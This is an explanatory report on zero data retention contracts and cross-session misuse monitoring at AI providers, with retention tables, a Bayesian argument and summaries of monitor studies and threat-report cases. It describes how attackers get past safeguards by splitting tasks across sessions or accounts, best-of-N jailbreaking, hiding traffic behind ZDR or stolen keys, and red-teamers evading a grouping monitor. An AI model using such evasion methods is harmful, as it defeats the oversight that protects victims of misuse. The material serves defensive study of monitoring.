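# Zero data retention and the detection of AI misuse across sessions

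## How AI providers use stored prompts to detect misuse

Under zero data retention (ZDR), an AI provider does not store a customer's prompts and responses after answering, apart from stated exceptions. Banks, hospitals and law firms want it because they send confidential material to AI models. Without it, companies like OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft may keep the text for a month or more, partly to detect misuse. They search stored text for signs that someone is using a model to commit fraud, break into computers or work towards a weapon. Deleting the text immediately protects the customer's confidential material better but leaves the provider with less to search.

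### Prompts, sessions and accounts

A prompt is whatever a user sends to a model, such as a question or an instruction, often with files attached. A response is what the model sends back. A session is a series of related prompts and responses, such as one conversation or one long job for an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). An account is the person or organisation that signs in and pays.

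Most people use these models through a consumer chat plan, free or paid, such as ChatGPT or Claude. The app saves conversations so that users can return to them. As of July 2026, under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a chat that the user deletes disappears from the history immediately and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days.

Businesses more often use an API, or application programming interface, which lets programs communicate with each other. A company's software sends a prompt to the provider's servers, gets a response, and shows it to users in the company's own product. One API account can therefore serve thousands of people whom the provider never deals with directly.

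What a provider stores can depend on the customer's contract. Large organisations often negotiate an enterprise agreement, which replaces or adds to the standard online terms. In November 2026 Google reserved the right to log suspicious prompts sent to most of its own models on Google Cloud, but by default it exempted customers with a negotiated master agreement. Businesses also have to ask for zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI gave it only to customers it had approved, and not on ChatGPT's consumer tiers, according to Channel Insider's August 2026 article *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

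### One request through an ordinary API account

Suppose a small company sells a coding assistant that runs on a provider's API under the ordinary terms. One of its users asks for a script that finds every server running an out-of-date login service on a network. System administrators often ask for such scripts, but someone planning a break-in might too.

The company's software sends the prompt with a key that identifies the account. It may also send a safety identifier, which is a stable code for each user. OpenAI recommended this identifier but did not require it in November 2026. The company makes the code by scrambling an email address or user number, so OpenAI can tell that two requests came from the same person without learning who that person is.

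Providers start screening before the user sees an answer, using classifiers, which are automated systems that score text for particular kinds of harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers, built from Claude models, that run at the same time and each detect a different harm. If one detects a possible attempt to write malware, Anthropic can add instructions to steer the model's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the model from answering at all. OpenAI may withhold a response while it runs further checks, and if the request fails them, the user sees none of the answer. A notice that such a check is running does not mean that OpenAI has found a violation, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* (July 2026). Providers screen answers as well as prompts. Microsoft, whose Foundry service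 hosts models from OpenAI and others, filtered both in real time under its May 2026 terms.

All of this has to happen on an enormous volume of text while the customer waits, which limits how much computing the provider can use for any one request. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers its defences against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, acknowledges that, as a compromise, the classifiers in live use were smaller than the ones Anthropic had earlier put through a public attack challenge.

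The script request passes, and the user gets the script. The provider then adds an entry to its abuse monitoring log, which it keeps to enforce its usage rules. OpenAI's log can hold the prompt, the response and the classifiers' results. In November 2026, OpenAI kept such a log by default for nearly every API feature (audio transcription was one exception). Since March 2023, OpenAI has trained its models on API data only if the customer opts in, but the abuse logging does not depend on that choice.

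Google Cloud logs prompts in two ways, depending on the model. For most of Google's own models, it starts logging only after a classifier detects something suspicious. For models that Google designates as "Advanced AI", which include Anthropic's Claude Fable and several of OpenAI's GPT models, it logs every prompt and response. Logging only after suspicion stores far less of what innocent customers write, but the record may lack the less suspicious requests that led up to an alarming one.

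Storing prompts lets a provider analyse them after the model has responded. Anthropic's safeguards report says offline classifiers can outperform real-time ones because nobody is waiting for an answer. Anthropic also uses what it calls hierarchical summarization, which condenses each interaction into a summary and then analyses the summaries for misuse at the account level. The company gives automated influence operations as an example of abuse that may look like a violation only in aggregate. The coding assistant's user might be another example. A request for a network scan means little by itself, but it looks more suspicious if someone using the same identifier spends the next two weeks asking how to get past a login, avoid leaving entries in system logs and move large files out unnoticed.

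Human reviewers see only a fraction of the traffic, after automated screening. Microsoft's system looks for recurring content or behaviour that suggests abuse, and then may select a sample of the customer's prompts and responses for review. AI models review the sample by default, and human reviewers are added where necessary. These reviewers are authorised employees who work from secured computers, need a manager's approval for access, and retrieve individual requests by number. Human review can also clear users who were wrongly flagged. Under Google's *Abuse monitoring* policy for its Gemini API (February 2026), an employee who looks at flagged text may confirm or correct the automated verdict.

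Enforcement usually escalates in steps. Google's policy begins with an email asking about the customer's use, then moves to temporary limits, suspension and finally account closure. Under OpenAI's guide to its safety checks, written for GPT-5 and still in place in November 2026, an organisation that repeatedly crosses a high risk threshold receives errors and a warning email. If the requests continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. Safety identifiers are important here because they let OpenAI block one user without blocking the organisation's other customers, although OpenAI said it could not currently unblock an individual identifier.

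If nobody flags the text, the provider deletes it at the end of its storage period, which is commonly thirty days.

| Service | Date of terms | What goes into the log | Storage period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | November 2026 | Prompts and responses from nearly all features | Up to 30 days |
| Google Gemini API | February 2026 | Prompts, added context and responses | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | November 2026 | Prompts, after a classifier detects suspicious activity | Up to 90 days |
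| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models | November 2026 | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

Anthropic has described its default retention of API data in two ways. Its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* said in June 2026 that the company would delete API text within 30 days. Its *API and data retention* said in November 2026 that the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models, for which it requires 30 days of retention. The November document refers readers to the commercial policy for standard terms, so its stricter wording may cover only what individual API features store in order to work.

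A legal duty or a suspected violation can extend these default retention periods. Anthropic's June terms allowed it to keep the text of a flagged chat for up to two years.

### What a request leaves behind

A trace is anything left after a request that could later help show misuse. The four kinds of trace differ a lot in what an investigator can do with them.

The text of stored prompts is the most useful data for detecting misuse. Investigators can reread it, rule out false alarms, run improved classifiers on older traffic, and compare requests from different days. If a request looked harmless when it arrived, its wording can serve as evidence only if someone can reread it later.

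Classifier scores and flags contain much less information than the text itself. A score might record that a request looked 80% likely to involve malware, and a flag that it passed some threshold. Providers can keep these after deleting the text. Anthropic's June 2026 terms allow it to keep the scores on a flagged chat for up to seven years, compared with two years for the text. Once the text is deleted, an investigator could still see that an account had triggered a malware classifier eleven times one spring, and could compare those flags with new ones. But nobody could check whether the classifier had been right, or tell a security student from an attacker, since both can produce the same scores.

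Providers can also use account data to detect misuse. OpenAI uses the term "system data" for information that contains no customer content, such as account details, usage statistics, billing information and support requests. This data can help to show that two accounts belong to the same customer, or that a quiet account has suddenly become very busy. Anthropic looks for such changes by comparing spikes in activity with an account's typical usage. A spike may be the first sign that someone has stolen a customer's key, but account data does not show what the thief asked for.

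The last kind is application state, meaning data that a feature has to store to work. In November 2026, OpenAI's Responses API, an interface for building chat and agent products, stored response data for at least 30 days by default, and OpenAI kept uploaded files and saved conversations until the customer deleted them. Anthropic stored batch jobs (large sets of requests that a customer submits together) for 29 days, and kept the transcripts of agents running on its own servers until the customer deleted them. Application state can contain the same text as the abuse log and be kept for longer. But it is unreliable as evidence, because it exists only if the customer used a feature that stores data, and the customer can often delete it. A customer who wants to hide misuse can choose features that store nothing.

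### Judging requests singly or together

Per-request screening is automated checking of one request and its response, with no memory of earlier requests. It can still cover earlier turns of a conversation, because software that holds a conversation over an API often resends them with each new prompt. When a new session begins, the check has no information from previous sessions. Cross-session monitoring links requests over time, across conversations or accounts, so it requires some record of earlier requests.

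OpenAI and Anthropic both hold that screening each interaction separately misses some serious misuse. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the safety systems then compatible with ZDR judged interactions individually, while some serious risks might become visible only across several. Anthropic went further in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026), arguing that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is "not sufficient" because the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. Each company was introducing a new system for monitoring stored text when it made its argument, so neither was neutral. But neither had an obvious commercial reason to exaggerate, since many of their customers dislike retention.

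The case for storing prompts is clearest for attackers who keep trying. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (June 2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. In Anthropic's public attack challenge, which used eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 participants got past the classifiers on the first question. Only four of them managed all eight, and those four needed about 50 hours each on average. That is a good result for per-request screening, but it also means that a successful attacker may leave many hours of failed attempts. These would stand out in a log, and immediate deletion would erase them.

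Customers still have serious reasons to want their data deleted. Anthropic heard from companies whose rules tightly restrict who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and those rules exclude reviewers at an AI company. To add another firm that stores such data, these companies must also notify their own customers, rewrite contracts and meet internal requirements for storage and audits. OpenAI's customers raised similar concerns about health and financial records, business plans and unpublished research. However well a provider guards its log, keeping one creates another copy of confidential data that a hacker could steal.

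A provider that deletes prompts can still keep some information about misuse. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, as they stood in November 2026, a ZDR customer that crossed certain thresholds of suspicious activity could still lose access, much like any other customer, and OpenAI also blocked individual suspicious requests. A provider can count suspicious requests without storing their text. But the count can include only requests that looked suspicious when they arrived, and a patient attacker will try to send requests that don't. How well a provider can detect misuse when it deletes prompts immediately therefore depends on how much of that misuse looks suspicious in a single request.

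## What is lost when each request is judged alone

A single request, such as one for a network scan, makes a provider only slightly more suspicious. Twenty such requests can make it strongly suspicious, but only if it still has some record of the first nineteen when the twentieth arrives.

### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose the odds that an account belongs to an attacker are 1 to 1,000,000, and the account then sends a request that attackers send twice as often as other customers do. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the old odds by the ratio of those two frequencies, called the likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is 2, so the odds rise to 2 to 1,000,000. A provider that blocked every such request would turn away about 500,000 innocent customers for each attacker it stopped.

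If the account sends 20 such requests, and each is independent evidence, the odds double 20 times:

(1 / 1,000,000) × 2^20 = 1,048,576 / 1,000,000 ≈ 1.05

That is a probability of about 51%. The provider can do this calculation only if it kept the necessary data.

A provider that keeps nothing starts again from 1 to 1,000,000 each time, so the twentieth request looks exactly as harmless as the first.

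Another provider might delete the text but keep a flag whenever a request looks very suspicious, for example when attackers are 100 times as likely as other people to send it. Some ZDR terms let a provider keep classifier results like these. This works well against a clumsy attacker, because three such flags multiply the odds that the sender is an attacker by a million, which brings them to even. But none of the 20 requests in the example comes close to the threshold, so the patient attacker is never flagged and the provider learns no more than if it had kept nothing.

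A provider that keeps every score, however low, can multiply them all together.

| Requests so far | Odds if the provider keeps nothing | Odds if it keeps only strong flags | Odds if it keeps every score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1,000,000 | 2 to 1,000,000 | 2 to 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 2 to 1,000,000 | 2 to 1,000,000 | about 1 to 1,000 |
| 15 | 2 to 1,000,000 | 2 to 1,000,000 | about 1 to 30 |
| 20 | 2 to 1,000,000 | 2 to 1,000,000 | about even |

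A provider could compromise by deleting the text and keeping all the scores, which take up almost no space and contain nothing the customer wrote. The example seems to support this compromise if the 20 requests are independent evidence, but in practice they usually won't be.

### Related requests and false alarms

Suppose the account belongs to a student on a network security course. Her requests all come from the same course, so whatever made the first look suspicious will probably make the others look suspicious too. Each request after the first might therefore raise the odds by only 20%, bringing them to about 64 to 1,000,000, which is still far from even. If she rewords the same question 20 times, the odds should hardly move from 2 to 1,000,000. A provider that doubled the odds each time might ban her by mistake.

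Requests can also be more suspicious together than they look when scored separately. Copying a company's login page and writing a password-reset email are both ordinary tasks. But someone who gets both in separate conversations, for a company they don't work for, may be putting together a phishing kit. The provider can't find that connection from the scores alone. It needs the text, or at least a note of what each session produced.

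Even when the odds are calculated correctly, about half of the accounts with even odds of belonging to an attacker belong to innocent people. Even odds might justify a closer look at an account, but hardly a ban. Because attackers are so rare, small error rates also affect many innocent people. If ten of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to attackers, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts will flag about 100,000 of them.

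A careful calculation would also lower the odds that a customer is an attacker when the customer makes requests that attackers seldom make. Otherwise, anyone who used the service heavily for long enough would look suspicious. But if harmless requests lower the odds, an attacker can offset suspicious requests by sending many harmless ones.

### Experiments on monitors with memory

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much an attacker gains by splitting up a task. They assembled 50 hard multiple-choice questions about biology that safety-trained models refuse and weaker models get wrong. When they asked GPT-5 directly, it got 1.3% right because it refused nearly all of them. They then had a weak model without safeguards break each question into innocent-looking parts, send those to GPT-5 and combine the answers. Accuracy rose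 to 50.6%. The gain was much smaller for models that had refused less when asked directly, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which went from 77.7% to 81.2%.

The split-up prompts were also harder to detect. The team trained a classifier on examples of the attacks, and its AUC was 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks and 0.76 on split-up prompts. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

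The researchers then gave the monitor a memory. For each simulated user, it kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a history of up to 400, and a language model read them together. With Llama-3-70B, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the much smaller Llama Guard classifier, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so a memory seems to help less if the model reading it is weak. Keeping the most suspicious prompts worked better than keeping the most recent ones, which an attacker could push out with harmless requests. But an attacker who sent enough harmless requests could still raise the false-positive rate (the share of innocent users that the monitor flags) for every classifier in the study.

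Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested whether starting a new session for each part of a task helps an attacker. They tried two harmful projects on nine models, for a total of 1,080 runs, and counted a run as a success if the attacker obtained at least half of the components. The attacker succeeded in 18.7% of runs when requesting everything in one prompt, 26% when spreading the parts over one conversation, and 37.4% when using a separate session for each part. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful increase.

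A monitor called Magnet has a long-term memory that contains no conversation text. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model checks the AI's answers against the list and records a yes or no for each component. The monitor adds these results to a running inventory for that user and flags the user once the inventory covers enough of any one attack. Harmless sessions remove nothing from the inventory, so an attacker gains little by sending more of them. But because the inventory can only grow, an innocent person with varied work might eventually be flagged. The inventory will also not contain the components of any kind of attack that the experts did not foresee.

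In principle, a provider could keep such an inventory after deleting the conversations. In a test on 336 cases, Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, while a monitor that judged each session separately caught 44.6%. Isak and Dressman did not publish false-positive rates, but their other figures are consistent with a set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases, in which Magnet wrongly flagged six harmless cases (about 3.6%) and the other monitor flagged three (about 1.8%).

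If those inferred rates are right, a flag from Magnet multiplies the odds of misuse by about 21, and a flag from the session-by-session monitor by about 25. Magnet's memory helped it catch many more attackers, but did not make each flag stronger evidence of misuse. At starting odds of 1 to 1,000,000, an account that Magnet flagged would still almost certainly be innocent. Someone would have to investigate further, and would have little to examine without stored text.

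Both of these monitors assume that the provider can link all of a user's sessions. An attacker can open several accounts, so *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) compared conversations across accounts. In its test attack, one AI agent planned a hacking task and gave small, innocent-looking parts of it to other agents on separate accounts. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught this attack only about 20% of the time. It caught nearly every attack that was split in the same way within one conversation.

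The team's monitor gives each new conversation a suspicion score and groups it with earlier conversations on similar subjects, even if they came from different accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the worst examples together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. The monitor added negligible delay for about 99% of simulated traffic.

| Experiment | What the monitor remembers | Attacks caught without memory | Attacks caught with memory | False positives |
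|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isak and Dressman | Components one user has obtained | 44.6% | 75.0% | About 1.8% without, 3.6% with (inferred) |
| Brown and colleagues (2026), 10 harmless conversations per attack conversation | Similar conversations from all accounts | 75.0% | 81.1–87.2% | 2.72% without, 2.35–3.09% with |
| Brown and colleagues (2026), 100 harmless conversations per attack conversation | Similar conversations from all accounts | 55% | 65.8% | 1.47% for both |

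The memory helped at both ratios, but the researchers found that its advantage shrinks as the volume of harmless traffic grows very large. Real traffic probably contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack conversation. A false-positive rate of 1.47% would also be hard to accept, because a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse about 14,700 of them.

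Six people then spent two months trying to beat the monitor, with full access to its scores. They found that an attacker who varied the wording could scatter related requests among different groups and delay detection. The researchers changed the design to reduce that problem. To their surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same trick even after switching accounts. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) likewise lists near-copies of refused requests as a strong sign of repeated jailbreaking. A provider could recognise near-copies by keeping a numerical representation of each refused request instead of its text.

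Per-request screening can often include the earlier turns of a conversation, but in the same exercise these did not substitute for records from other sessions. Brown and colleagues found that the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens (word fragments) and then levelled off.

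Detection also has to come at the right time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on agents' conversations and marked a "harm window" in each attack, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. A flag before the window interrupts work that is still harmless, and a flag after it comes too late. Monitors that judged the agent's actions detected split-up tasks well, with an AUC of 0.95, but all the monitors were poor at placing their first flag inside the window, even though each attack took place in a single conversation with every earlier step available. If timing is difficult even there, cross-session monitoring may often be more useful for finding and banning an attacker than for preventing the first harm.

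### Cases from Anthropic's threat reports

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to try to break into the systems of about 30 organisations. The group succeeded in a few cases. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers' software split each intrusion into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. Anthropic attributes the eventual detection to "the sustained nature of the attack".

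Anthropic did not say which records led it to detect the activity. Its investigators analysed the pace and volume of requests, which reached several operations per second, and compared the amount of data going in with the amount of text coming out. A provider could calculate these measures from usage data without storing any text. But the company also described individual intrusions step by step, including how Claude mapped a victim's database, extracted passwords and sorted the results by intelligence value. Investigators probably needed the content of the sessions to reconstruct these steps. Anthropic did not say what kind of accounts the group used or what retention terms applied to them.

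Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, describes the operation against roughly 50 organisations. Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates, used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products, scout foreign government networks and break into systems. They stole student data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. The operators ran this work as parallel projects and saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, so they could continue in each new session from where the last one had stopped. Anthropic again did not say which records revealed the operation or what kind of accounts were involved.

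It was more forthcoming about some of the other cases in the September report.

| Case | What started the investigation | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Russian propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic | A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner | One account, type not stated |
| Fake grassroots political posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI | One account, type not stated |
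| Iranian spyware aimed at people inside Iran | Not stated | Free Claude accounts across 16 single-user organisations |
| A platform serving virus researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude | A classifier blocked one request | Grey-market and fake accounts, plus a ZDR service |

Several of these cases resemble the laboratory attacks. Claude refused nine out of ten of the Iranian group's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less well when the group broke the work into smaller pieces and spread them over later sessions. A group in northern Yemen that was developing guided missiles also divided its work so that no single session revealed the full purpose. The group got as far as test-firing a rocket, apparently without success.

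The operators of a network of fake dating apps used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real people over two weeks in April 2026. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the way the operators made money from it was visible within any single exchange. The volume of traffic and the links between accounts might have looked odd, and a provider can keep a record of both without keeping the conversations.

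### Misuse on accounts without records

These cases cannot show how common misuse is on ZDR accounts. Suppose a provider detects half of the operations on accounts with logs and none on accounts without them. It would publish the same threat report whether the accounts without logs contained no operations or fifty. Anthropic also says its cases are not typical misuse, since it chose the most notable and novel ones.

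Published cases probably also overrepresent careless attackers. Anthropic identified three Iranian propaganda operations partly because their operators, despite using VPNs and foreign phone numbers, told Claude where they were and which institutions they worked for. More careful operators would have left less evidence, and they are also the most likely to look for an account that keeps no records.

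There are reasons to expect less misuse under ZDR. OpenAI, for instance, approves these customers individually, and a bank or hospital with a negotiated contract is unlikely to be a front for hackers. But the person using an account may not be the customer who signed the contract. One French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen API keys, and mixed his traffic with that of the keys' owners. If one of those owners had had ZDR, the provider would presumably have deleted the hacker's prompts along with the owner's.

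The virus-research platform is the clearest published evidence that people use ZDR to hide what they are doing. In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Investigators found that such requests would normally have passed through a platform for life scientists that disguised its users' location and used a ZDR service to hide the content of their requests. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm, and similar research can help to develop vaccines. But the work was planned at a military research institute, and the company found the combination worrying enough to investigate.

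Anthropic was able to learn a lot about this platform partly because the platform's developers also used Claude through accounts outside the ZDR service. If they had used only the ZDR service, investigators would have had a blocked request and much less to follow up. The case shows that hidden use of this kind exists, but not how often it happens. Anthropic goes further and argues that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires some data retention and checks on who the users are.

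To find the few worrying projects in stored records, a provider has to examine a lot of innocent people's unpublished work. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science.

### Would blocking or outside evidence have been enough?

The classifier that blocked the chikungunya request had no memory of earlier requests, and Anthropic found evidence that it had blocked every exchange associated with that request. Another researcher planned work on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals over weeks and thousands of messages, but classifiers on the stronger models confined the project to Anthropic's weakest ones, which Anthropic judged gave only limited help. The company also found none of the misuse described in the report on its Fable and Mythos models, apart from one attempt to copy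 a model's abilities. Perhaps providers should focus on improving per-request screening on their most capable models instead of retaining customers' text.

An investigation can also start with evidence from journalists, rival companies or victims, who all see parts of an operation that the AI provider does not. One French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites, and the link between the sites was publicly visible because they posted nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. A hacked company may have detailed records of the intrusion on its own servers.

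But outside evidence usually appears after an operation has begun, and someone still has to connect it to an account. In the Central African case, the tip prompted an internal review, and what Anthropic learned from the account's behaviour helped it build automated detection for similar operations. A provider that had deleted the text could still ban an account identified by a tip, or monitor its later activity. But it could check the account's past activity only if the customer had kept records and let the provider scan them.

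Better blocking can't always separate harmful requests from legitimate ones. Two researchers in the September report used Claude to study and redesign toxins, largely with medical aims, and Anthropic's biological classifier let most of the work through by design. The same requests could have helped develop a painkiller or a weapon. A stricter classifier would have stopped both, along with the work of many legitimate scientists. Knowing who the user is and what else they have asked for may be the only way to tell the difference.

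But keeping records doesn't guarantee that a provider will use them in time. The dating apps exchanged about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied across many sessions without intervention. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virus-research platform, the operator returned within days.

A provider could measure how much its records contribute to detection by rerunning its detection systems on confirmed operations, using only per-request results and usage data, and counting how many it would still have found. Anthropic published no such count in either report. The test would cover only operations the provider had already detected.

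## What zero-retention contracts delete and what they leave

Under a ZDR contract, the provider mostly promises not to keep the text of prompts and responses. It can usually still keep account data and at least some classifier results. The promise often doesn't cover features that need stored text, such as file uploads, so two customers with the same contract can leave very different evidence depending on which features they use.

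### OpenAI's two arrangements

OpenAI has two arrangements for businesses that don't want their text in its abuse monitoring log. Both keep prompts and responses out of the log. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, the customer can still use every API feature, including those that store text. Under ZDR, OpenAI also stops some features from storing text elsewhere. As of November 2026, customers needed OpenAI's approval for either arrangement and had to accept additional requirements.

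ZDR and Modified Abuse Monitoring differ most clearly in how they treat a setting called "store". When an app sends a prompt through the Responses API, OpenAI by default saves the response for at least 30 days so that the app can retrieve it later. A developer can prevent this by setting store to false. Under ZDR, OpenAI treats the setting as false even if the developer sets it to true, so a programming mistake can't create a record. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI follows the developer's setting, so a customer who keeps the default stays out of the abuse log but still leaves a copy of each response on OpenAI's servers for at least 30 days.

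Many features store text even for ZDR customers. If a law firm with ZDR uploads a contract as a file, OpenAI keeps the file until the firm deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the firm has set. OpenAI also stores saved conversations, batch jobs and the examples customers upload to adapt a model. When a model sends data to another company's tool, that company's retention policy applies.

Even the features that ZDR covers keep some data briefly. OpenAI stores a response for about ten minutes if the app asked for it in the background, and audio output for an hour so that a conversation can continue. It may also keep an encrypted cache for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model. The cache holds the model's intermediate calculations so that they don't have to be repeated when the next prompt begins with the same text. None of this data lasts long enough to help an investigator follow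 someone over several weeks.

OpenAI probably keeps classifier scores under both arrangements, because both exclude only customer content from the log and OpenAI treats classifier results as metadata. If these terms are read literally, OpenAI can record that a prompt scored high for malware without keeping the prompt. That would also explain how OpenAI can cut off a ZDR customer that crosses its thresholds for suspicious cyber activity.

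An approved customer can choose a different setting for each project. A company might reasonably use ZDR for its legal department and ordinary logging for its marketing department. But anyone with the right permissions can also start a ZDR project and do the sensitive work there, so a provider that compares a customer's requests over time may see only the less sensitive ones.

Some customers take one of these arrangements for reasons unrelated to the abuse log. For example, a customer must have Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR to have OpenAI store its data in Japan, India or Canada. A Japanese company that wants only to keep its data in Japan therefore has to keep its text out of the abuse log too. In Europe, customers can also qualify through two newer arrangements that let OpenAI keep some text for safety purposes.

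### Anthropic's Legacy ZDR

Anthropic calls its ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement Legacy ZDR, to distinguish it from a newer one in which the customer stores the records. Anthropic enables Legacy ZDR separately for each organisation. If a bank with ZDR sets up a second organisation under the same account, standard terms apply to the second until Anthropic enables ZDR there too.

The arrangement covers the API and Claude Code when a business uses it with API keys. It does not cover Anthropic's consumer plans, Claude for Excel, the chat interfaces of the Teams and Enterprise plans, or anything a developer types into the test page on Anthropic's website. A company's software can therefore run under ZDR while Anthropic stores the chats of the company's employees.

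Legacy ZDR also excludes Anthropic's most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception. In November 2026 these were the three versions of Claude Fable 5 and the three versions of Claude Mythos 5. A customer can use them by accepting 30-day retention in one workspace, a subdivision of its account, and keep ZDR in the others. This makes it hard to misuse these models without leaving a record, but nearly all the misuse described in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report took place on its other models.

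Legacy ZDR does not cover several features, and a customer may use one without noticing. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block these features. Most requests that use them go through, and Anthropic stores the data under the feature's ordinary terms. Customers whose accounts are set up for American health-privacy rules usually get an error message instead.

A developer can accidentally take web searches outside ZDR by upgrading the web search tool without turning off its result filter. Newer versions filter results by running code on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic may keep data from code execution for up to 30 days. Such leftover data is a poor basis for detecting misuse because it comes mainly from customers who weren't paying attention.

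Anthropic's zero-retention promise covers prompts and responses but not classifier results. Its June 2026 terms let it keep classifier results for flagged chats for up to seven years.

| Arrangement | Text | Classifier scores | Account data | Application state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Modified Abuse Monitoring | Not in the abuse log | Apparently kept, up to 30 days | Kept | Same as under ordinary terms: at least 30 days for Responses API by default, until deletion for files |
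| OpenAI, ZDR | Not in the abuse log | Apparently kept, up to 30 days | Kept | Up to 24 hours for covered features; until deletion for files, batch jobs and saved conversations |
| Anthropic, Legacy ZDR | Not stored, unless flagged (up to 2 years) | Up to 7 years for flagged chats | Kept; profiles of end users until the customer deletes them | Little or none for covered features; 29 days for batch jobs, up to 30 days for code execution, until deletion or expiry for files |

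### Buying a model through Google, Microsoft or Amazon

Google Cloud gives customers with a negotiated master agreement much of what ZDR offers without their asking. On most of Google's own models, a default exemption for these customers leaves misuse investigators without the suspicious prompts they would most want to read.

Retention terms for the same model can also depend on where the customer buys it. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon in two ways. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic is the data processor (the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf) and offers ZDR on the same terms as on its own API. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is the processor, and its retention terms apply. Google Cloud likewise has a version of Claude that Anthropic manages and one that Google manages. Anthropic is the processor for Claude in Microsoft Foundry.

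A customer that moves its software from one Amazon service to the other may notice no change in the model's answers, but it now relies on a different company's promise about its data. An investigator at Anthropic would also have to ask Amazon for any records of what the customer did on Bedrock.

### Who polices the users?

OpenAI makes customers with ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, and for any moderation and reporting the law requires. This could work well at a bank whose only users are its employees. The bank knows who they are, may already keep records of what they do on its computers, and can discipline or dismiss them.

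Leaving the detection of misuse to the customer is likely to work less well when the customer is a small company whose app anyone can join with an email address. Such a company probably employs nobody who can recognise an attempt to make a nerve agent. It may delete the prompts itself because it has advertised its app as private. It also can't see what its users do in other apps built on the same model, so someone who divides a project among five apps may look harmless to all five companies.

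Some customers may also be hiding the misuse themselves. A contract that required the operators of the disguised virus-research platform to report their users would have achieved very little.

Customers have a reason to police their users, because a provider can cut off the whole account if too many requests look suspicious. But this threat works only for misuse that the provider's classifiers detect. To find misuse that the classifiers miss, the provider has to pick out one user's behaviour from the combined traffic of everyone who uses the app.

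Suppose a company sells a writing assistant to 40,000 people through one API account with ZDR. Each user sends about 30 requests a month, or 1.2 million in total, and a classifier rates one in a thousand innocent requests as mildly suspicious. The account then has about 1,200 such ratings in a normal month, and chance typically moves that number up or down by about 35. If one user starts preparing a phishing campaign and sends 20 requests that get the same rating, the total rises to about 1,220. That is within the normal variation, so the provider has no reason to investigate.

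If the provider knows which user produced each score, it can easily spot the 20 requests without their text. An ordinary user of this app would receive a mildly suspicious score about once every three years, and this user has received 20 in a month.

OpenAI's safety identifiers can link requests from the same end user. Anthropic lets customers create profiles of their end users and, even under zero data retention, keeps them until the customer deletes them. These profiles contain no prompts or responses. Misuse scores alone would still not distinguish a phisher from a security student, but the provider could give the user's identifier to the app's owner, who may know the person's name and may have kept the text.

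These identifiers are optional, so their usefulness depends on the customer's cooperation. A customer could send the same code for everybody, or a new one for every session, and the provider might not realise. An attacker can also open several accounts in the app with different email addresses.

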